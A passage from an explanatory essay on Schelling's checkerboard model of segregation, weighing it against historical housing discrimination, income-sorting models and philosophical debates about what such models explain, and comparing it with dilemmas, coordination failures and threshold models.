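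The preferences were not mild either. *Inequality and Segregation* (Sethi and Somanathan, 2004) cites a 1963 national survey in which only 39 per cent of white respondents disagreed that white people had a right to keep black people out of their neighbourhoods. People who believe they have that right may not only move away but also sign covenants, put pressure on estate agents or attack newcomers' houses. Schelling's agents can only leave, so they never stop anyone from moving in.

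The effects of exclusion do not depend on what black families want. Most black respondents in Detroit told interviewers that they would live in a mixed area, and an open market would have let many of them into white districts, some of which might then have tipped. Exclusion instead concentrated all the black demand for housing in a growing city on the few streets at the edge of the existing black area. Those streets changed rapidly because black buyers were kept out of white districts elsewhere. A neighbourhood can therefore tip because of discrimination somewhere else, and the speed of its change is weak evidence of how residents would have behaved if black buyers could have gone anywhere.

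Discrimination also continued after it became illegal. One form is *steering*, in which an agent shows buyers or tenants different neighbourhoods according to their race. Davis and colleagues cite studies of housing discrimination by the economists Peter Christensen and Christopher Timmins, published in 2022 (*Sorting or Steering*) and 2023, as evidence that it has not disappeared. Steering makes it hard to infer preferences from addresses, because a black family in a mostly black area may have preferred it or may never have seen the listings elsewhere.

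Logan and Parman argue that economists have neglected explanations based on *stratification*, which hold that advantaged groups maintain inequality because they benefit from it. On this view, preferences about neighbours themselves need explaining. If good schools, loans and public services go to the areas where white residents live, a white family that cares only about schools has a reason to avoid mixed areas, and the policies that direct those resources have shaped its apparent racial preference.

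Logan and Parman also caution against reading too much into any one measure. The dissimilarity index for black and white Americans in 2020 was 0.24 between states, 0.42 between counties, 0.59 between tracts and 0.67 between city blocks. Officials drew tract borders to enclose people of similar race where practicable, which raises measured segregation. Covenants and lending rules often applied to whole subdivisions, while the homeowners Bayer and colleagues studied reacted to the house next door, so a cause that looks weak at one scale may be strong at another.

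### Why rising black incomes did not end segregation

Income differences, the other cause Schelling set aside, explain less of the segregation than one might expect. Around 2000, about half of black Americans lived in middle- or upper-income households, compared with about a fifth in 1960. Yet black households in every income category remained highly segregated. If income alone had kept the groups apart, segregation should have fallen most among the better-off.

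Sethi and Somanathan showed that smaller income gaps can even strengthen segregation. Their city has two neighbourhoods of equal size. Households care about the average income of the area, its racial mixture and what they have left after paying rent. They may like mixed areas best, as long as they prefer an area of only their own group to one of only the other. The result depends on the gap in income between the groups:

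1. If the two groups have the same incomes and live apart, both areas are equally rich. A black household that moves to the white area gains no richer neighbours and gives up living among its own group, so it stays. Segregation is stable.
2. If the gap is moderate, the white area is noticeably richer. The most affluent black households will outbid the poorest white ones for a home there, and segregation breaks down.
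3. If the gap is very large, hardly any black household can outbid a white one. Sorting by income then separates the races almost completely, and segregation is stable again.

This holds where the black minority is substantial, as in Chicago or Detroit. Income gaps there could narrow while segregation persisted or grew, even if both groups became more tolerant. White attitudes did soften, and by 1996, 86 per cent of white respondents rejected the idea that whites had a right to keep blacks out of their neighbourhoods. But when income gaps are small and people like mixture enough, the model has both a segregated and an integrated equilibrium, and which one a city ends up in depends on its history.

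Sethi and Somanathan deliberately left steering and unequal access to loans out of their argument because they considered those effects well understood. The argument also assumes that money is all anyone needs to compete for a home. It therefore explains how segregation could outlast both legal exclusion and most of the income gap, but not how cities became segregated.

### How choice can keep what law began

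In his 1971 article, Schelling allowed that individual choice might deserve only "third place" among the causes of the American ghetto, behind organised discrimination and economic sorting. Nothing in the historical record justifies ranking it higher for the period before 1968. The ranking is less certain for the decades since, because individual choice may be strong enough to keep a city divided even if it was too weak to divide it in the first place.

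House prices can help distinguish segregation imposed by whites acting together from segregation produced by individual choices. If whites use laws and covenants to confine black families to a few districts, black families compete for scarce homes and pay more than whites for similar housing. If black families can live anywhere and separation persists because whites want white neighbours, whites should pay more. The economists David Cutler, Edward Glaeser and Jacob Vigdor made this comparison in 1999 and concluded that whites' collective action to exclude black families explained segregation in the middle of the twentieth century. They found that "decentralized racism", in which whites pay more to live in mostly white areas, had since taken its place.

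The rents that Davis and colleagues collected fit the later picture. Between 1970 and 2000, rents inside minority clusters varied little with distance from the border. Inside white clusters they rose with distance, and three tracts from the border they were 37 to 53 per cent higher than inside the minority clusters. These are average rents, so larger or better homes may explain part of the difference.

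Once a city is divided, people with moderate preferences about their neighbors may do nothing to change it, since few families will move alone into an area where the other group lives. A law that kept black families out of a neighborhood in 1940 can therefore affect where their grandchildren live, long after its repeal.

Government action can also directly prompt residents to move. A study of mid-century public housing, summarised in the magazine National Affairs, found that white residents left in large numbers when the government built projects in neighbourhoods whose black share was already in a plausible tipping range. The projects reinforced existing segregation, although the effects largely stayed within the project neighbourhoods. The government's decision about where to build and the residents' decisions to leave were parts of one process, and ranking one above the other would be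 arbitrary.

Suburbs built since 1968 are harder to reconcile with the view that choice only preserves old divisions. They had no established residents who could leave and no enforceable racial covenants, yet white newcomers in the 1970s and 1980s still concentrated in the suburbs with the fewest minority residents. Steering by real estate agents and zoning rules that kept out cheaper homes may explain some of this. But if part of it was free choice, then choice helped create new segregated areas as well as maintain old ones, through avoidance more than through tipping.

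Sethi and Somanathan suggest that if a city is segregated because of its history but would also be stable if mixed, short-term incentives for integration could have permanent effects. They add that the mixed city would be more sharply divided by income, because affluent black and white families would share one area and poorer families of both groups the other. Even some people who strongly prefer mixed neighbourhoods might not be better off.

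## What kind of explanation the model gives, and how it compares with other unintended outcomes

Schelling's model leaves out the ordinances, deeds and lending rules that divided American cities long before he devised it. Some readers conclude that it explains nothing about those cities. In a short note, *The Schelling Model* (2012), the statistician Cosma Shalizi called the model extremely beautiful and praised what it teaches about outcomes that nobody wants, but wrote that it has "absolutely nothing to do with origins of racial segregation" as Americans practised it.

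Whether that is a serious complaint depends on what the model is for. Ravichandran (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology*, distinguishes between models that reproduce a social phenomenon, models that explain it and models that suggest how to intervene. The checkerboard clearly reproduces separation, but philosophers and economists disagree about whether it also explains it, and in what sense.

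### A counterexample or a cause

On the most modest reading, the model is a counterexample. Schelling's city divides without deliberate policy or residents who strongly want to live apart, though people often assume that one or the other must be responsible. He claimed little more than this in *Micromotives and Macrobehavior*, where he wrote that such an exercise can discredit propositions beginning "It stands to reason that", and can persuade us that certain mechanisms could work. A counterexample does not have to resemble any actual city, and Shalizi could accept this one without changing his verdict.

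Philosophers call an account of how something could come about a *how-possibly explanation*. *What are General Models About?* contrasts the use of Schelling's model for this kind of explanation with a general ecological model, which is valuable largely because it applies to many actual populations of plants and animals.

The economist Robert Sugden's *Credible Worlds* (2000) argues that Schelling wanted more than a counterexample to a general claim. Before introducing the checkerboard, Schelling's 1978 chapter describes the cafeteria of a baseball training camp, where players may be happy at a mixed table but uncomfortable joining six players of the other colour. If Schelling had wanted only to refute a general claim, he would not have needed to persuade readers that people really feel this way.

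Sugden argued that deduction alone cannot take us from Schelling's checkerboard to a real city. Taken literally, the model implies only that people would separate if they lived on a checkerboard, came in exactly two colours and followed Schelling's rule. Applying this result to Chicago requires generalising, as we do when we see segregation in Baltimore, Detroit and Pittsburgh and expect to find it in Cleveland because similar forces are probably at work there. In Sugden's account, the checkerboard is one more city from which to generalise, except that Schelling made it up. We can trust the generalisation to the extent that the invented city is credible, much as characters in a realistic novel are credible because people like them could have existed.

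This kind of inference can run in more than one direction. If we know that people mildly prefer their own group, the board gives us a reason to predict separation. If we also observe separation, we have some reason to think the preferences help cause it. Sugden considered another possible reading, in which we infer the preferences from the separation, but this conflicts with Schelling's conclusion that patterns usually don't reveal motives.

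Sugden also drew a stronger conclusion from the model than it supports. He reported that separation develops at every level of demand except complete indifference to colour, and suggested that the extent of segregation in real cities may not depend on how strong the preferences are. But Schelling's own boards separated only slightly when agents wanted a third of their neighbours to be like them, and a board of very demanding agents can stay mixed. A model city can therefore be credible and still mislead someone who has tried only a few versions of it.

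#### Is a credible story a possible one?

*Is credibility a guide to possibility?* (Sjölin Wirling 2021) raises a more general doubt. In Philip K. Dick's story *The Minority Report*, police rely on people who can foresee the future to arrest others for crimes they have not yet committed. The story is coherent, although such foresight may be impossible. If a model is credible in the way a story is, then a credible model may also describe something impossible. A judgement of credibility is a reliable guide to possibility only if whoever makes it has the right background knowledge, and Sjölin Wirling argues that philosophers have not said what that knowledge is.

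The interesting question is whether tolerant people could end up living apart, given people and housing markets roughly as they are. Nobody doubts that the laws of nature allow it, so physical possibility is too weak a standard here, and there is no agreed account of the stronger sense of "possible" that the question requires.

For Schelling's model, though, researchers have gathered some of the missing knowledge. The typical white respondent in Detroit wanted a clear white majority, so a board on which everyone wants half their neighbors to be from their own group does not describe that city's residents. But Bruch and Mare's corrected simulation, which used the Detroit answers, also ended in high segregation. This result is better evidence of a possible cause than the appeal of the original story.

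#### Leaving other causes out

The philosopher Uskali Mäki replied to Sugden that the checkerboard works by isolation, like a laboratory experiment. It has no collective action, forceful zoning, large differences in income or price, or differences between locations, so only the link between individual preferences and residential patterns remains. Sugden had already objected to this view that leaving things out of a real city, such as Norwich, would never produce a checkerboard, which Schelling constructed himself.

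Even if the board does isolate a cause, there is good reason to doubt that the cause has the same effect in a city, with the effects of discrimination and income simply added on top. The philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that social causes combine in this way, like forces in physics, but Sugden found his argument inadequate. In Sethi and Somanathan's model, a smaller income gap between the groups can make segregation more stable. Exclusion from most of a city can also make the remaining districts tip faster. Measuring how much preferences separate people on a board therefore doesn't tell us what share of a city's segregation those preferences caused.

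### Segregation among people who want to be outnumbered

The philosophers Muldoon, Smith and Weisberg also ran simulations in *Segregation That No One Seeks* (2012), but gave their agents the opposite preference to Schelling's. They placed 498 agents, divided equally into three types, on a board of 35 by 35 squares with opposite edges joined. An agent was content only if its own type made up less than a third of all the agents within a certain distance. Otherwise it moved up to ten squares in a random direction and settled on an empty square. The researchers varied the distance from one square to 24.5, far enough to see the whole board, and ran the model 100 times for each distance.

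When agents looked fewer than five squares away, small clusters formed and dissolved, and the board did not always settle. At distances from five to 24 squares it always settled, and about three-quarters of the time each type gathered in clusters. The clusters were largest, at about 33 agents, when agents looked about 16 squares away. When agents could see the whole board, it never settled, because each type made up exactly a third and nobody could be in a smaller minority than that.

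Clusters form because agents who live close together see almost the same area. If a plus would be in the minority on one square, it would probably be in the minority on the squares next to it too, so other pluses settle there. An agent who sees up to eight squares away has 197 squares in view, including its own, and at this density about 80 are occupied. It can live in the middle of a solid cluster of 20 pluses and be content, since 20 out of 80 is only a quarter.

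These agents therefore got what they wanted. When they looked eight squares away, the types were more mixed at that distance than in a random scatter, but more separated at distances below about 5.5 squares. The agents neither sought nor minded these small clusters, because they didn't care who lived next door in particular. Muldoon and colleagues went too far in concluding that segregation tends to follow whenever everyone bases decisions on the same trait, whatever their attitude to it. About a quarter of their own settled boards showed essentially no segregation, and Pancs and Vriend's boards stayed mixed when agents disliked majorities and minorities equally.

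The study adds another motive that can produce clusters, which makes it harder to infer a cause from a pattern. If clusters appeared only when everyone's threshold was between 40 and 45 per cent, we could learn a good deal about a city's residents by finding clusters there. But clusters appear when people avoid the other type, when they seek out their own type and even when they want to be outnumbered. Muldoon and colleagues argue that we can therefore learn more about the actual cause from a fragile result with realistic assumptions than from a robust one.

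Sugden counted robustness in the model's favour, reasoning that a result that survives a change from squares to triangles or hexagons may also survive a change to actual streets. Robustness does make it safer to predict separation from a known preference, but it also makes it less safe to infer the preference from the separation. It can also count against the model, because if nearly every version predicts segregation, a city that stays mixed for decades is evidence that the model leaves out something essential.

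### What the model helps us understand

Aydinonat (2007), in *Models, conjectures and exploration*, called the checkerboard model a partial potential explanation of segregation. It is potential because it describes what could produce segregation, and partial because it covers only some of the causes. Aydinonat considers it valuable because it improves the chances of explaining particular cases well.

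Ylikoski and Aydinonat (2014), in *Understanding with theoretical models*, suggest judging the model as one of a cluster of related models and as an item on a menu of possible explanations. They distinguish a *causal scenario*, an account of how a particular outcome came about, from a *causal mechanism scheme*, an outline that researchers can fill in differently for different cases. Schelling supplied a scheme, and they argue that a scheme can improve our understanding of a case even if it does not describe the actual cause.

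The study of suburbs by Davis and colleagues shows that Schelling's model can help researchers understand a pattern it doesn't fully explain, though they did not present the study that way. They traced much of the apparent tipping to white households choosing the whitest suburbs, which is not Schelling's explanation. But researchers looked for tipping only because his model predicts it, and the comparison with tipping showed what was distinctive about the suburbs.

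Kuorikoski and Ylikoski set a more demanding test in *External Representations and Scientific Understanding*, using Schelling's family of models as their running example. They hold that understanding something means being able to answer what-if questions about it correctly. Understanding therefore comes in degrees, and it always concerns a contrast, such as why a city is divided rather than mixed.

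Schelling's model is better at explaining why segregation persists than how it began. It shows that moderate preferences can keep a city divided after discrimination is banned, which someone who has never seen the model might not expect. That is useful for explaining why segregation outlasted the Fair Housing Act. The model can't help answer how Baltimore would have developed without its 1910 ordinance, because nothing in it corresponds to an ordinance. Shalizi's remark is about origins, where the model is weakest.

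Kuorikoski and Ylikoski also warn that people often overestimate how well they understand something, which is a constant danger in modelling. The risk is especially high with Schelling's model, because anyone can watch a board divide in ten minutes and come away feeling that they know why cities are segregated. Bier, in *The Simple Societies of Complex Models*, asks for much more attention to the social side of such simulations, partly so that they do not reinforce injustice. Schelling's model could do so if readers took its story, in which nobody excludes anybody, for the history of American housing.

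### Dilemmas and coordination failures

Segregation on Schelling's board is one of many outcomes that people produce together without wanting them. These outcomes differ in ways that matter to anyone who hopes to change them.

In *Micromotives and Macrobehavior*, Schelling discussed ice hockey players who would not wear helmets by choice, although many of them might have voted for a rule that made everyone wear one. Suppose that a helmet's protection is worth 2 to a player, and that playing bareheaded against an opponent in a helmet gives an advantage worth 3 to one player and costs the other 3. The payoffs for two rivals, with the first player's payoff first, are then:

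| | Rival wears a helmet | Rival plays bareheaded |
|---|---|---|
| **Player wears a helmet** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Player goes bareheaded** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Going bareheaded is better for each player whatever the rival does, since it gives 3 instead of 2 if the rival wears a helmet and 0 instead of −1 if the rival doesn't. Both players therefore go bareheaded and get 0, although they would each get 2 if both wore helmets. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player has one choice that is always best for that player, but everyone is worse off when they all make it. Only an enforced rule would get both players to wear helmets, because each would gain by breaking a promise to do so.

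An overused commons works the same way with more people. Suppose ten herders share a pasture, and each can add a cow. The cow earns its owner 10 but thins the grass, which costs each herder 2, including the owner. Adding the cow is worth 8 to its owner whatever the others do. If all ten add one, each earns 10 and loses 20.

In a *coordination failure*, by contrast, people are stuck in a bad equilibrium although a better one exists, and no one gains by moving first. Ruth and Karl at the wall table are an example. Schelling's book describes a seminar that dies out although enough people would attend if they expected the others to come. In his 1971 article he listed typewriter keyboards, screw pitches and the side of the road people drive on, conventions that can persist even when they are inefficient. An agreement is enough to fix a coordination failure, because once everyone has switched,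 nobody wants to switch back. Schelling remarked that a simple device can sometimes replace an agreement, as daylight saving does when it gets a whole country up an hour earlier.

#### Which game is segregation?

Suppose a city has two areas with plenty of empty homes, and all 100 pluses live in the west and all 100 zeros in the east. Under Schelling's flat utility, everyone already has the highest possible payoff. The separation is unintended, but no other arrangement would make anyone better off, so it is neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a coordination failure.

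Now suppose everyone has the peaked payoff from Zhang's simulations, which rises evenly from 0 with no like neighbours to 1 in an evenly mixed area, then falls to 0.6 for someone who lives only among their own type. In the divided city everyone gets 0.6. A plus who moves east alone becomes one of 101 residents there and gets about 0.02. If 42 pluses moved together, they would each get 0.59, less than before, but 43 would each get slightly more than 0.6. If all the other pluses then followed, everyone would live in an evenly mixed area and get 1.

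This is a coordination failure rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because the best place to live depends on where the others live. A plus does best in the west if the other pluses live there, but in the east if everyone lives there. The agreement to live in the east needs no enforcement, because once all 200 people are there, nobody wants to leave. A plus who went back to the empty west would get only 0.6.

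Other preferences bring the game closer to a dilemma. Suppose an agent's payoff peaks at 1 when 60 per cent of its area's residents are its own type, and is 0.9 when half are and 0.6 when all are. If each area starts with 50 pluses and 50 zeros, an agent who moves gains slightly, because its type's share in the new area rises from 50 per cent to about 50.5. As pluses gather in one area and zeros in the other, the gains from moving grow, until the city is divided and everyone's payoff has fallen from 0.9 to 0.6. An agreement to stay mixed would now need enforcing, as a helmet rule does. Schelling's remark that "freedom of choice" can be "nothing more than the lack of enforceable contract" fits this case well. But the best area for a plus still depends on where the other pluses go, whereas a hockey player's best choice does not depend on what other players do.

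| Situation | Is one choice best whatever others do? | Would another arrangement be better for everyone? | Would it last without enforcement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helmets or the pasture | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ruth and Karl at the wall | No | Yes | Yes |
| Divided city, flat utility | No | No | Does not apply |
| Divided city, half and half is best | No | Yes | Sometimes |
| Divided city, a 60 per cent majority is best | No | Yes | No |

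The entry is "sometimes" because the answer depends on how people move. In the example with 200 residents, everyone stays in the mixed area, but on Zhang's fully occupied board, trades that leave neither partner worse off break down the mixed pattern. Segregation has an externality in common with the helmet and pasture examples, since movers ignore their effect on their neighbours.

If a city is segregated because of a coordination failure, a temporary policy that gets enough people to move at once may integrate it. If the situation resembles a dilemma, neighbourhoods will separate again when the policy ends. Limits on the number of each type, such as the cap Schelling proposed for his single neighbourhood, would then have to stay in place.

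### Crowds and thresholds

In Granovetter's threshold model, each person joins an activity, such as a riot, once a certain number of others have joined. That number is the person's threshold. In Granovetter's best-known example, 100 people stand in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the second person's threshold were 2 instead of 1, nobody would follow the first rioter. A newspaper might describe the first crowd as violent and the second as peaceful, although they differ only in one person's threshold.

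Schelling's tipping neighbourhood has the same sensitivity. In the earlier example of a district that tipped at its eleventh black family, the chain of departures included five households that accepted up to 15 per cent black neighbours. If those five had accepted 20 per cent, like most of the others, the chain would have stopped at 16 per cent, and the district would have stayed there until ordinary sales took it past 20. The district's average tolerance would have been almost the same.

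The models differ in who influences whom. Granovetter's crowd has one type of person, and each person who joins makes the others more likely to join. Schelling's models have two types, and a white family that moves in encourages other whites to come and may drive blacks away. A family that leaves one street also has to live on another, whereas a rioter can just go home. On the checkerboard, the family's arrival in its new place may start another chain of moves. So a crowd with given thresholds has a single outcome once someone starts, which can easily be found by counting, while the outcome on a checkerboard also depends on where everyone begins and who moves when.

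### The invisible hand

Unintended outcomes can be good. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that a merchant who seeks only his own gain is "led by an invisible hand" to promote the public interest without intending to. The philosopher Robert Nozick later used the term *invisible-hand explanation* in a neutral sense, for an account of how a pattern that looks designed came from a process in which nobody intended it. He listed Schelling's model of segregation among his examples.

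Schelling's model gives an invisible-hand explanation in Nozick's sense, because the clusters on a finished board look as if someone had drawn their borders, though no one did. Schelling addressed Smith's sense in 1971. He saw no reason to believe that an "unseen hand" separates people in a way that nobody intends but that matches some collective preference, since inflation and bank failures also arise from individual decisions without matching anyone's wishes. He noted that people acting alone often cannot affect the overall result, only their own position within it.

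Prices guide Smith's merchant. Under the right conditions, the price of bread makes the buyer cover what the flour and labour cost other people. A family that moves pays the seller, but usually pays nothing to the neighbours it leaves or joins for how the move affects them. The invisible hand can work for housing in special cases, as in Zhang's house-price model. With most other preferences in these models, nothing ensures that people's moves will produce the city they would like best.

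Schelling also listed patterns that are neither good nor bad to the people who produce them. When a short man marries a tall woman, neither intends to mix the population's genes, but many such marriages together have that effect.

### What "emergent" can mean

Writers often call the segregation in Schelling's models *emergent*, but they don't all mean the same thing. Some mean only that nobody intended it. That describes the checkerboard model, where agents choose where to live but not the overall pattern. It poorly describes American cities before 1968, where residents signed covenants to keep streets white.

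In *Emergence*, the physicist Ross McKenzie (2025) defines the term by novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack. A piece of gold is shiny, but a single gold atom is not. Segregation is emergent in this sense because a cluster has a size and a border, which a single household lacks. But this does not explain why people find Schelling's result surprising, since a random scatter also has clusters, though smaller ones, and those don't surprise people. The result is surprising because agents who ask for only a third or half of their neighbors to be like them end up with four-fifths.

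Another meaning is that one cannot predict the pattern without running the process. Sethi describes a demonstration that supports this. Sixty agents fill a checkerboard in a regular alternating pattern, with only the corners empty. Each wants more than a third of its neighbours to be like itself, and all of them are content. According to Sethi, Schelling removed 20 agents at random, put five of them back on random empty squares, let the discontented ones move, and found a highly segregated board every time. The mixed board is still an equilibrium, but the agents don't return to it. A list of equilibria would include both kinds of board without showing which one the agents reach, as Pancs and Vriend's small board confirms.

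McKenzie counts unpredictability among the subjective marks of emergence and notes that nobody has established whether it is necessary or sufficient for novelty. Schelling's model illustrates this subjectivity, because its behaviour has become more predictable while its rules have stayed the same. In 1971 Schelling had to move the counters to find out what would happen. Mathematicians have since found quantities that rise or fall with every move, and can calculate roughly how long the separated stretches on a large ring will be. These results also count against the idea that emergent patterns are irreducible, if that means that facts about the parts cannot explain them. The proofs start only from the agents, their preferences and their rule for moving. The exact map is still hard to predict because it depends on the order of the moves.
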